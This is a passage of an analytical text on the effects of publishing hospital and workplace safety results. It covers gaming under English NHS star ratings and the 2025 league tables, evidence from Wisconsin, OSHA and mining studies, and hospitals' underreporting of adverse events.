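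Surgeons' death rates carried no automatic penalty, but hospitals' star ratings did have consequences. Between 2001 and 2005 the government gave every English hospital trust a yearly score of zero to three stars. The score depended mainly on a short list of key targets, most of them about waiting times. A longer list of other indicators and inspectors' findings counted for less. A trust that did badly on the key targets lost stars however good its medicine was. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control, while chief executives of trusts with zero stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood, whose saints and reactive gamers come from their study of this system, report that the health secretary called the first 12 zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen" and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

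The measured results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by early 2004 about 5% did. Ambulance services had been required since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and many had fallen far short. Performance jumped in 2002–03, when the same target began to count towards their public star ratings and missing it could harm a manager's career. By the end of that year, even the worst service was reaching nearly 70%.

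Some of the improvement existed only in the recorded times. If crews drive as fast as they can and staff record times honestly, the number of arrivals should change smoothly from one minute to the next. Some services instead recorded many arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside. A service that reaches 700 of 1,000 urgent calls in time needs 50 more to hit the target. If crews reach another 60 in the ninth minute, staff can meet the target by altering 50 of those times.

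Bunching can occur without falsification, because a controller may send the nearest crew to a call that is about to miss the deadline. But inspectors found that around a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls they put in that category varied from under 10% to over 50%, far too wide a range to reflect differences in how ill people were.

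To meet the four-hour target for emergency waits, some hospitals brought in extra staff for the week in which the government measured them, and some left patients in ambulances outside until the department could be confident of seeing them in time. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, an eye hospital met its target for new outpatients without falsifying anything, by postponing follow-up appointments, which nobody counted. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

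Wales had a health service similar to England's and also set waiting-time targets, but its government published no star ratings and did not dismiss managers who missed the targets. Waits fell a long way in England, while Welsh patients went on waiting much longer. The Welsh auditor general complained in 2005 that the system there in effect rewarded failure. In 2013, Gwyn Bevan and Deborah Wilson treated the difference in policy as a natural experiment and concluded that naming and shaming had worked in England and that relying on trust had not worked in Wales. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland and also found that waits fell further in England, without apparent damage to other aspects of care.

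Publicity cannot be credited with all of this. English managers risked dismissal as well as embarrassment, and confidential ratings might have worked just as well if they had carried the same threat of dismissal. The comparison is between targets combined with naming and penalties, and targets with almost no consequences attached. Most of the targets also concerned speed. An organization can shorten a queue by spending money and working harder, and it can see straight away whether it has succeeded. Preventing rare deaths is harder to manage in this way.

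### Mortality ratios and the palliative care code

Death rates for whole hospitals gave staff a different way to influence the results. Dr Foster published the hospital standardised mortality ratio for named hospitals. This is the number of actual deaths divided by the number a formula predicts, multiplied by 100. A ratio of 100 is average, and a higher one suggests too many deaths. The formula takes account of whether staff recorded a patient as receiving palliative care, which relieves suffering in people who are not expected to recover. This adjustment is meant to prevent a hospital from looking dangerous because it cares for many dying people.

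But the adjustment means a hospital can lower its ratio by adding the code to more patients' records. Suppose a hospital has 1,100 deaths when the formula predicts 1,000, giving it a ratio of 110. Its coders go back through the notes and add the palliative care code for 200 patients, which raises each patient's predicted risk of death from 30% to 80%. Expected deaths rise by 100 and the ratio falls to 100. Coders normally assign codes after the patient has left or died, so they can know the outcome when they choose the code.

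*Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, an American paper on death rates after surgery, describes a drastic increase in the percentage of British deaths recorded under palliative care between 2006 and 2013, and cites it as an abuse of performance data. Hospitals certainly had an incentive to record more deaths this way, but intent is as hard to establish as it was in New York. The percentage would also rise if hospitals hired more palliative care specialists, or if coders began to record palliative care that they used to leave out.

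The increase may also have reinforced itself. Once analysts refit the formula to new national data, hospitals that have not adopted the code start to look worse, so even an honest hospital has a reason to adopt it. When the Department of Health introduced its own hospital mortality indicator in 2011, it left palliative care out of the adjustment. That removes the reward for using the code, but it makes hospitals with many dying patients look worse than they are.

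### The league tables of 2025

England returned to ranking whole hospitals in September 2025. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 on a series of measures, and its average score determines which of four segments it belongs to. NHS England then ranks trusts by segment first and by average score within each segment. It publishes separate tables every quarter for acute hospitals, for mental health and community services, and for ambulances.

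The measures cover waits for operations, cancer diagnosis and emergency care, along with finances, productivity and staff surveys. Only a small part concerns safety, meaning deaths and injuries. The Nuffield Trust, a health policy institute, objected in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the rankings can't include many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival, and that trusts may concentrate on whatever raises their rank fastest.

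Managers again have a personal stake. Lawes reports in *Best and worst hospitals revealed in landmark league table* that the government promised top trusts more freedom and investment, said that senior managers of persistently low-ranked trusts could lose pay, and offered extra pay to leaders who go to struggling trusts and turn them around. The last incentive is a sensible addition because ambitious managers had good reason to avoid failing hospitals under the star ratings.

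A financial deficit can lower a trust's ranking, because NHS England does not allow a trust in deficit to rise above segment 3, whatever its other results. In the first tables, 120 of the 205 trusts were in deficit. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital had the eighth-best average score among 134 acute trusts, 1.68, but came 28th. Queen Victoria Hospital, a specialist trust, was joint 29th with a score of 1.70. In a later edition of NHS England's *Acute trust league table*, it scored 1.58 and was second in the country. Its average had moved by only 0.12 on a three-point scale, although the change in rank would look like a transformation to a reader.

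Chance and arbitrary boundaries can also make rankings misleading. NHS England's own guidance gives the example of a trust near the top whose true position could be anywhere from third to 90th, because it did very well on some measures and badly on others. Danielle Jefferies of the King's Fund, another policy institute, told Lawes that a single ranking hides differences between departments, and between the several hospitals that one trust may run. Eight of the top ten acute trusts in the first table were specialist centres, which mostly don't run a general emergency department. The Society for Acute Medicine objected in *SAM “remains deeply concerned” about publication of NHS league tables* (2025) that the tables ignore deprivation, which means some hospitals have sicker patients and fewer resources.

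The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) examined the tables after a year of publication. According to a summary by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, it found five problems and concluded that the method needs to be simpler and more consistent. But NHS England has increased the number of measures for acute trusts from 23 to 35, according to pslhub, a patient safety website. More measures make any single one harder to game, but they also make it harder for staff to work out why their hospital's rank changed.

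### Has anything improved since?

In the last quarter of 2025–26, the average score improved from 2.39 to 2.30, the best of the year. The share of trusts meeting their plan for 18-week waits rose from 29% to 65% in a single quarter. NHS England urges caution because performance varies with the season and there was no earlier year to compare. It is also hard to tell how much the tables contributed, because every trust in England entered them at once, leaving no unranked group, and the government was pressing hospitals to cut waits in other ways.

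The movements of individual trusts are little more informative. Between the first and second tables, 38 trusts changed segment. NHS England attributed six of these changes to the deficit rule and found that only eight reflected a statistically significant change in score. Another nine trusts had a significant change in score but stayed in the same segment. In total, 17 of the 205 trusts had significant changes, whereas a 95% test would flag about ten from ordinary variation alone.

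A few of the 17 changed the data they submitted as well as, or instead of, their care. Birmingham Community Healthcare came last of 61 in the first non-acute table. Its score then improved by 0.37, which NHS England attributes to the trust submitting complete figures on urgent community response for the first time. The score of Oxleas, a trust in south-east London, worsened by 0.54 because a change in how it reported certain waits lengthened its list of people waiting over a year. Both trusts were probably reporting more accurately than before.

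George Eliot Hospital ranked 121st of 134 at the launch. It then improved by 0.47 on several measures of how quickly patients got care, which looks more like real change. But trusts near the bottom tend to recover somewhat anyway, as New York's worst-rated hospitals probably did. Large swings can also reverse. The Tavistock and Portman, a mental health trust, lost 0.55 in the second quarter and gained it back in the fourth, both times because of its finances.

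Trusts care how they look in the tables. Humber NHS's *Trust is Top Performer in National League Tables* (2026) advertised the trust's climb from 19th to seventh of 61. RJAH's *Latest national 'NHS league tables' published*, from an orthopaedic hospital in Shropshire, announced that the trust was in segment 2 and was discussing with NHS England how the data reported its rates of *C. difficile*, a gut infection patients can catch in hospital. Such discussions may correct an error or merely improve the trust's reported figures, and the announcement alone does not show which.

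The next measure added to the tables will be corridor care, the practice of leaving patients on trolleys and chairs in corridors. In December 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026) announced a faster timetable for ending it. Bennett (2026), in *NHS Corridor Care League Tables*, reports that case counts will become a key measure of hospital performance from April. An average of 3,558 patients a day were left in corridors in October, and 19 trusts accounted for almost 43% of the cases. Forty trusts must report no cases in their emergency departments by March 2027.

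A case counts once a patient has spent more than 45 minutes in a clinically inappropriate place. Hospital staff decide which places are inappropriate and record when the 45 minutes begin, much as ambulance services once decided which calls were life-threatening and when a crew had arrived. Recorded stays may begin to bunch at 44 minutes, or ambulances may begin to queue outside, as similar bunching and queuing have occurred before in the English NHS.

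## Comparisons that isolate publicity in Wisconsin hospitals, American workplaces and mines

Programmes that publish safety results usually change several things at once, as New York's heart surgery reports and England's star ratings did. If care improves afterwards, it may be because hospitals were named, because they were measured for the first time, or because they feared the regulator.

Ontario's hospitals had no report cards on bypass surgery (CABG) in 1991–93, received confidential ones from 1994 and public ones from 1999. Campanella and colleagues report that a 2006 study by Guru and others found a 29% fall in the risk-adjusted death rate between the years without reports and the years of confidential reports, with no further fall once the reports were public. During the confidential years, deaths in hospital also fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada. This suggests that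 measurement, rather than publicity, lowered the death rate, although hospitals that had already made the easy improvements had less left to gain by the time their results were published. A stronger test would use different kinds of reporting for different hospitals at the same time.

### Public, private and no reports in Wisconsin

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that bought health care together, published a report called *QualityCounts* on 24 hospitals in the south of the state. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected in several kinds of care, including childbirth and heart treatment. To get people to read it, the Alliance listed the hospitals in order of performance, distributed the report with the Madison newspaper and sent it to employees' homes.

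For comparison, Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned each of the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on its own results or no report. The 24 hospitals in the public report were included because they served the Alliance's area, not by random assignment. The three groups were similar in size and performance at the start, but the 24 also sold care to the organization that published their ratings, so both a customer and the public were watching them.

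Nine months after the release, hospitals in the public report were doing significantly more to improve care than either of the other groups, especially where their scores were low. Asked about seven possible ways to reduce complications in childbirth, they reported using 4.1 on average. Two years after the release, the researchers checked whether results had changed. They concentrated on childbirth, where hospitals had differed most:

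| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hospitals entered the group | Served the Alliance's area | Random assignment | Random assignment |
| Hospitals compared on childbirth | 20 | 37 | 41 |
| Worse than expected in 2001 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Still worse than expected two years later | 1 | 10 | 7 |

Poor scores tend to drift back towards the average, but that should have helped all three groups about equally. Seven of the eight poor performers in the public report recovered, compared with a third of those with private reports. But the numbers are small, and if two more of the eight had stayed poor, chance could easily explain the difference between the public and private groups.

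Hibbard's team also compared average changes in score, allowing for hospital size and the precision of each score. The public and private groups improved equally, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. This result differed from the simple count mainly because one large regional hospital in the public report had got worse. Without that hospital, the average improvement was 0.69 for the public group, 0.37 for the private group and 0.10 for hospitals with no report, and all the differences were significant. But dropping a hospital because of its result is hard to justify, and even without it the private group improved about half as much as the public group.

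The experiment's most secure finding is that confidential feedback helped, because the hospitals that received it were chosen at random. Publicity probably led to further improvement among the worst performers, but the evidence comes from a few hospitals that were not randomly assigned. Results for heart care were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

Publicity did not work by getting patients to switch hospitals. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays among the Alliance's members and their families and found no shift away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones. Such a shift was unlikely in Wisconsin because more than 85% of the area's doctors worked with only one hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too.

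As hospitals had expected, the report affected their public image rather than their share of patients. Before it came out, 40% of people surveyed could name a low-rated hospital when asked which ones had more errors or complications. Immediately afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report could, and two years later 46% could. Only 10% of this group had used it to choose or recommend a hospital in those two years, but almost half had talked about it with someone.

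### Press releases about workplace fines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in just over half of American states, can inspect only a small share of workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of them in 2016. But OSHA can also publicize what it finds. When it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, it issued a press release listing the plant's violations, and the local newspaper ran the story that day.

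OSHA's regional offices followed their own rules on press releases until May 2009, when headquarters told them to issue one whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this threshold to separate the effect of publicity from that of inspection.

Suppose OSHA fines one factory $39,000 and another $41,000. Both were inspected in the same way and probably have similar safety problems, and the $2,000 difference is unlikely to matter much. But the second factory is more likely to appear in the newspaper. If later results differ sharply between cases just below the cutoff for this added publicity and cases just above it, publicity is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

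The comparison would fail if employers or inspectors could control which side of the $40,000 threshold a fine fell on. OSHA had not announced the threshold, and Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports no unusual cluster of fines on either side. Before 2009, crossing $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that threshold, so something else about a $40,000 fine is unlikely to have produced the effect.

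Johnson's main interest was the neighbours of the fined workplace. Their managers and workers might read the story and realize that they could be next. Johnson's *Online Appendix* gives the results for workplaces in the same sector within 5 km over the following three years. When a fine was just over the line, later inspections of these neighbours found 0.40 fewer violations on average. But offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the press release was what mattered, its own effect must have been about four times as large:

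0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Neighbours of workplaces fined just below the line averaged 2.3 violations, so a press release cut violations by about 73%.

This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about a fifth to the elimination of every violation. Among workplaces in the same sector within a wider radius of 50 km, the effect was smaller, at about 30%, but easier to measure. Johnson's draft found no effect on other sectors at any distance. That makes sense, because OSHA sent its press releases to the trade press as well as local newspapers, and a builder has little to learn from safety violations at a poultry plant.

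Even the smaller effect is large when it reaches many workplaces. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research showing that an OSHA inspection reduces violations at later inspections of the same workplace by 48%. An inspection mostly affects the workplace inspected, while a press release also affects its neighbours. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The draft's figure was at least 40, because it counted only the roughly 20 nearby workplaces that OSHA later inspected. The estimate depends heavily on how many workplaces the news is assumed to have reached. OSHA would still need inspectors, since each press release reports the results of an inspection.

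The evidence is weaker for the workplaces that OSHA named. Those fined just above the cutoff for publicity had 1.4 fewer violations at their next inspections than those fined just below it, but the sample was small. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference fell by more than half and could have been due to chance.

The neighbours may have feared an OSHA inspection more than bad press. A manager who reads about a large fine nearby may conclude that inspectors are active in the area. Johnson tested a version of this explanation by checking whether neighbours fixed the particular problems described in the press release. They had 0.22 fewer violations of the rules that the fined workplace had broken and 0.22 fewer of all other rules. He takes this as evidence that they were not simply learning what OSHA was looking for. But they had fewer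 violations of the publicized rules to begin with. Violations of those rules fell by 25%, compared with 15% for the rest, so some neighbours may well have been preparing for an inspection.

Johnson also found that a press release reduced violations at nearby workplaces by about 1.8 per inspection in counties where more workplaces had unions, but had no detectable effect in counties with fewer unions. Fear of OSHA does not easily explain this difference, because OSHA could fine employers in both places. Organized workers, however, were better able to use a story about a dangerous workplace nearby to demand changes at their own. The effect also appeared larger where the main newspaper was a small local one, which was more likely to print the story.

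### Mine safety records in financial reports

Press releases gave most people information they could not easily have found themselves. A rule for mining companies lets researchers test whether publicity matters when the information is already public. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration inspects mines and issues citations for violations. Since 2000 it has posted each mine's record on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people, and Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks.

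The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out the resulting rule in *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). Companies that report to the SEC must include their mines' serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice after an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment.

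Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared the mines of 151 companies covered by the rule with other American mines from 2002 to 2013. Most of the others belonged to private companies, which the same inspectors visited but which did not have to file these reports. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the mines covered by the rule changed as follows relative to the rest:

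| Measure | Relative change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | 11% fewer |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | 13% fewer |
| Coal produced per hour worked | 7.1% less |

The safety gains came with lower productivity. Christensen and colleagues assume that labour costs equal about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so the lost productivity cost about 0.9% of revenue. Some summaries, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, describe this as a 0.9% fall in productivity, which makes the cost look much smaller than it was.

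Companies listed on the stock market might have reacted more strongly than private ones to the Upper Big Branch disaster itself. Christensen's team checked for such a difference in 2006, when another fatal explosion led Congress to tighten the rules for all mines. The two groups of mines responded alike, and their trends had matched before 2010. The team also found no sign that listed companies had sold their most dangerous mines to private owners. These findings make the comparison more credible, though they don't prove that the groups' trends would have continued to match after Upper Big Branch.

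Investors may have been the audience that mattered. Before the rule, share prices did not clearly react when the regulator posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterwards, when the company also had to file a notice, its shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five days. Mutual funds also sold more of their holdings, particularly funds that advertised socially responsible investment. However, the difference in share price reactions before and after the rule was only marginally significant, and 114 of the 151 companies never had to file such a notice in the years studied.

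The rule may also have improved safety in a way that did not depend on outside readers. Senior managers have to certify a company's financial reports, so after 2010 they had to put their names to its safety record every quarter. The head of a large company with a few mines might never have looked at that record before. Christensen and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data cannot separate it from the effect of publicity. If certification explains much of the improvement, a regulator could get similar results by making executives sign a confidential report.

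### Who counted the violations and injuries

Most of the improvements at workplaces and mines appeared in government inspectors' records. Hospital staff can lower the number of recorded incidents by not filing reports, but an employer who wanted fewer recorded violations had to fix the hazard, hide it during the inspection or persuade the inspector to overlook it.

Inspectors can be persuaded to be lenient, or can feel sorry for the people they inspect. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of restaurant hygiene in which inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary once restaurants had to show their grades to customers. Mine inspectors could have done something similar by recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to disclose. If they had, minor citations would have risen or at least held steady, but they fell too. Serious citations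 fell somewhat more, so inspectors may have been a little lenient, though the difference could be due to chance.

Injury counts need more suspicion, because mine operators report injuries themselves. If safety had not changed, companies could have produced the 13% fall by hiding about one serious injury in eight. This is unlikely. Christensen's team counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week. These are hard to conceal, and failing to report them can bring up to five years in prison. The new rule also did not require companies to disclose nonfatal injuries in their financial reports, so a company worried about those reports had more reason to avoid citations than to hide a broken leg, although reporting the injury might bring an inspector.

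The fall in coal production is also hard to explain by underreporting, because hiding an injury does not slow a mine down, but stopping to support a roof or clear coal dust does. Some companies may still have brought injured miners back to light work on the sixth day to keep them out of the count. But inspectors' citations and companies' injury reports fell by similar amounts, so most of the fall in injuries was probably real.

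The injury evidence from OSHA is less convincing, for a different reason. Johnson counted inspections that followed a death or an accident that put at least three workers in hospital. The count depends on employers reporting these events, as they must, but a death is difficult to hide. In the draft, such inspections were 47% less common among the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the line, yet crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only about a quarter. Together, these figures imply that a press release prevented more serious accidents than these neighbourhoods normally had. Serious accidents are rare, so chance has almost certainly exaggerated the effect. Johnson still concludes in the published article that injuries fell, which may be right, but the size of the estimate is unreliable.

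In Wisconsin, the childbirth ratings came from discharge data in which hospitals' own staff recorded complications. Hospitals in the public report had a stronger motive than the others to record fewer complications, which could account for some of their advantage over hospitals with private reports. However, hospitals whose ratings improved had reported an average of 5.7 improvement activities, compared with 2.6 at hospitals whose ratings stayed the same. Staff reported these activities too, but soon after the release, before anyone knew which ratings would improve.

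### Death rates for hospitals across the United States

Hospitals cannot easily hide deaths among Medicare patients, so deaths are a more reliable test than complications. In 2005, the federal website Hospital Compare began showing how often hospitals gave recommended treatments. In 2008, it added each hospital's death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

Joynt and others studied the change in *Public Reporting of Mortality Rates for Hospitalized Medicare Patients* (2016), using the records of 20.7 million patients from 2005 to 2012. Deaths within 30 days from the three conditions were already falling before 2008, and fell more slowly after the website began showing death rates. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers found no benefit and suggested that publication might have slowed progress.

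The study's design can't fully support that last suggestion. Progress may have slowed because hospitals had already made the easiest improvements, or because they had begun to treat milder cases at home and admit only sicker patients. To allow for general trends, the researchers used illnesses whose death rates the website did not publish. But a hospital that responded to its ratings with better nursing or faster tests would probably have helped patients with those illnesses too, which would hide some of the benefit. The study is still evidence against the hope that publishing death rates nationally would speed up an existing decline.

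An earlier evaluation found much the same. KFF Health News' *Study* reports that deaths from the three conditions were already falling when Hospital Compare began, and that the website seemed to reduce them little further once researchers accounted for that trend. Campanella's team list one modest exception, an 8% lower risk of death from heart failure. They also list a study of the same website that found better outcomes for heart attack patients between 2004 and 2006, but it compared the years before and after without a comparison group of hospitals outside the programme.

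*Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* compared 135 Japanese hospitals that joined a public reporting project with 135 matched hospitals that did not, using data on 30,220 heart attack patients from 2011 to 2013. Overall, 13.2% died in both groups, and the change in death rates over time did not differ significantly between them before adjustment for patients' risk. The study could have missed a moderate effect, since its results were compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 22% higher.

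Hospital Compare may have failed partly because so few people noticed it. KFF Health News found little evidence that patients used the site to choose hospitals, whereas Madison's newspaper delivered *QualityCounts* to its readers. Hospital Compare's results were also harder to act on. Lowering a hospital's pneumonia deaths involves many departments, and a manager may not know which one to fix, while an employer who reads about a missing guardrail knows what to fix.

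### What the systematic reviews conclude

Three reviews have tried to combine the evidence from health care. Campanella and colleagues found the most favourable result in 2016, when they pooled ten studies and found a 15% lower risk of death when results were published. Of the 27 studies in their review, 14 reported a benefit, nine found no significant effect, three had mixed results and one, by Dranove and colleagues, found harm.

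The 15% figure averages very different results. An estimated 99.1% of the variation between studies (the I² statistic) was beyond what chance would produce. The studies covered different illnesses, countries and kinds of report, and one tested a programme that also paid hospitals bonuses. Studies that compared the same hospitals before and after publication found a 15% lower risk on average, and those that compared different hospitals at the same time found a 9% lower risk, but chance could explain the difference. Campanella's team rated the evidence as low quality.

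Counting favourable studies can also mislead. Four of the 27 examined the same programme in Cleveland, Ohio. One found that deaths fell after publication. Another found that deaths fell about as fast in the rest of Ohio. A third found that for most conditions fewer patients died in hospital, but more died soon after going home. Hospitals may have been discharging dying patients earlier, which would lower a published count of deaths in hospital without saving anyone. The review also classed Ontario's results as a success for publication, even though the death rate stopped falling when the reports became public.

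Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in 2021 and found "moderate" evidence that publication improved care and clinical outcomes. They considered the studies too different to pool, so they called evidence moderate when more than half of the relevant studies found a significant benefit of any size. Under that rule, six small studies with slight improvements could outweigh five large ones that found none. A 2026 overview by Leivaditis and colleagues covers only heart and chest surgery.

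The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its 2018 review by Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues, *Impact of public release of performance data*, found the evidence "inadequate to directly inform policy and practice". The review covered 3.3 million patient encounters and 7,570 providers, according to NZ Doctor, but included only 12 studies. None of them provided evidence on adverse effects, so the review could not show whether any benefit came with harm to patients whom doctors had refused to treat.

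## What happens to incident reports when hospitals are named

A state that names hospitals when it publishes incident reports depends on those hospitals to report incidents that reflect badly on them. By contrast, hospitals have little control over a count of Medicare deaths, and mining companies have little control over how many citations an inspector writes.

The most direct way to test whether naming hospitals changes their reporting would be to compare the number of reports they filed before and after a state began naming them. No good study of this kind seems to exist. Even a large fall would be ambiguous, because the hospitals might have become safer or might have been reporting a smaller share of their incidents. To find out which, researchers would have to search patients' records for harm in the same way in both periods, then check how much of it the hospitals had reported.

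Minnesota provides limited evidence that naming hospitals does not stop them from reporting incidents. A 2003 law required the state's hospitals to report a list of serious events, and the state publishes each hospital's results. Most of the hospitals went on to report more events, probably because staff became better at identifying them, according to *Your hospital's medical errors may soon become public knowledge*, a trade press article. But mandatory reporting and publication began together, so there is no period of confidential reporting for comparison. Reports might have risen faster if the state had not published the names.

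### What hospital executives expected

In 2002 and 2003, Joel Weissman of Harvard Medical School and colleagues surveyed hospital executives about the effects they expected publicity to have. The team chose two states that required hospitals to report errors and could publicly name the hospital involved (Massachusetts and Colorado), two that required reports but kept them confidential (Pennsylvania and Florida), and two that didn't require reports (Georgia and Texas). Executives at 203 of the 320 hospitals contacted replied, according to *Survey reveals that hospital leaders are concerned*, a summary by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that funded the study.

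Most of the hospital executives surveyed disliked compulsory reporting without confidentiality. HealthDay's *Many Hospital Execs Oppose Mandatory Error Reporting* (2005) reports that 69% thought it would discourage staff from reporting errors inside the hospital, 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits, and 73% thought it would have no effect on patient safety or would harm it. The first result is the most worrying, because managers can still learn from an error their hospital hides from the state, but nobody can learn from one that a nurse never writes down.

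These are predictions, though, and executives answer for their hospital's reputation and legal bills, so they had reason to forecast trouble whether or not they expected it. English surgeons were similarly sure that publication made their colleagues avoid risky patients, but the records of bowel cancer patients did not support this. Weissman doubted the fear of lawsuits in particular, pointing to the University of Michigan's health system and the one for military veterans, where greater openness about errors had been followed by fewer lawsuits and smaller payouts. However, both examples come from individual health systems, and neither involved a state publishing a list of names.

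More than 80% of the executives wanted the names of both the hospital and the staff involved kept confidential. In the two states that already released hospitals' names, 22% were willing to see them released, compared with 4–6% elsewhere. Weissman thought that executives became more accepting of naming as they got used to it. That may be true, but such laws may also pass more easily in states where hospitals object less. If the replies were spread evenly across the states, the 22% is only about 15 people. Even in those two states, nearly four in five executives still opposed naming.

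Over 90% said their own hospital would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer said so for moderate or minor ones.

### How much goes unreported without publicity

For HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012), federal inspectors reviewed the medical records of 780 Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2008, identified the harm these patients had suffered, and looked for matching reports in state reporting systems. Hospitals had reported about 1% of the events.

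That figure makes hospitals look more secretive than they were. Many of the events happened in states with no reporting system, and most of the others were of kinds that the state did not require hospitals to report. Hospitals had to report only 35 of the 293 events in the sample, or 12%. They reported three of those 35, which is still a dismal rate. But in most of the cases they should have reported, the hospital's own incident system had not identified the event.

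When the inspectors repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018, state systems did little better. HHS OIG reported in July 2025 that state rules covered eight of the events hospitals had captured, but the states received reports of only one. Two of the seven missing events contributed to patients' deaths and two caused permanent harm. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestine, and the hospital could not confirm whether anyone had reported the event.

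Some of these failures look more like confusion than concealment. One hospital did not report a gut infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although the inspectors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Like the miscoding of pneumonia that could make a New York surgeon's results look better, this mistake happened to favour the hospital. The delay before the inspection may also have made the results look worse. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) notes that hospitals answered the inspectors' questions in 2023, about events nearly five years old, and the inspectors counted "don't know" as a failure to report.

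Hospitals were no more likely to capture events that caused severe harm than those that caused temporary harm, Fierce Healthcare reports. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17.

Publicity cannot explain most of this underreporting, because staff cannot conceal an event they have not noticed and few states name hospitals. *Adverse Event Reporting in Massachusetts and Other States* (Sheedy, Hanlon and colleagues, 2014) covered 28 reporting systems in 26 states and the District of Columbia. Six published results for each facility, 17 published only combined figures, and five published nothing. Incident counts therefore miss most harm even when hospitals have no publicity to fear. The inspectors did not separate the states that name hospitals from those that do not.

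But a hospital's failure to notice harm is not always innocent, since one that fears a published count can economise on looking.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the office's studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that seriously injured residents and put them in hospital. Careless paperwork may explain some of the missing reports, but 43% is a large share for falls that staff must have known about.

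### Two channels in Massachusetts

Massachusetts comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of public and confidential reporting. Since 1986, its hospitals have had to report serious events to two separate agencies. The Department of Public Health makes its reports available to the public by hospital. The Board of Registration in Medicine, which licenses doctors, keeps its reports secret, even from courts, and publishes only how many it received.

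| | Department of Public Health | Board of Registration in Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can see | Events at each named hospital | Total number of reports |
| What hospitals must report | A national list of 29 serious events | Unexpected serious outcomes, on the state's own list |
| Reports in 2013 | 959 | 983 |

The totals are almost equal, but they can't be compared directly to judge the effect of naming, because the agencies ask for different things. Sheedy and colleagues report that about 60% of the board's reports do not meet the department's definition, so only about 390 of the 983 do. The department's public channel therefore received more than twice as many of these events as the board's confidential one.

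This is the opposite of what one would expect if hospitals were keeping their errors from the public. But it is somewhat weak evidence, because the national list includes falls and severe pressure sores, which staff may not regard as unexpected outcomes. Sheedy's team also heard that some providers may report only to the board, which keeps their reports confidential, although the law requires them to report to the department too. When the board sees a report that seems to belong on the public list, it advises the hospital to check with the department. The two agencies otherwise share little information. Matching their reports event by event would show how often hospitals report only to the board, but *Holding Hospitals Accountable for Improved Patient Safety* (2008) describes the extent of such selective reporting as unknown.

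The same paper shows that the number of reports can change a lot even when publicity and safety have not changed much. In August 2003 the board wrote to hospitals that they were breaking the reporting law, and board members began to visit them. Confidential reports rose from 223 in the 2003 fiscal year to 544 in 2004, then levelled off at 552. Reports of fatal incidents rose from 134 to 299 between 2003 and 2004.

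Reported deaths doubled in a year because Massachusetts hospitals classified far more deaths as incidents after the letter. Deaths are easy to count, but someone has to decide whether a particular death was an incident. If the state had been publishing these reports by name, the hospitals that obeyed the letter would have appeared to be in crisis, while those that ignored it would have looked safe. About a third of eligible hospitals still filed no reports, and they faced no significant consequences.

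Confidentiality had not been enough to win doctors over, either. The paper attributes their long reluctance to the board's other job, disciplining them. Keeping a report out of the newspapers does little to reassure a surgeon if the report still goes to a board that can take away their licence.

### Pennsylvania's confidential system

Pennsylvania's hospitals filed almost 196,000 reports in 2006, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Advancing Patient Safety Through State Reporting Systems*. That is about 200 times as many as Massachusetts' public channel received in 2013, though Pennsylvania has only about twice the population. Pennsylvania does not tell the public which hospital an event happened in, so confidentiality appears to be very effective at encouraging reports.

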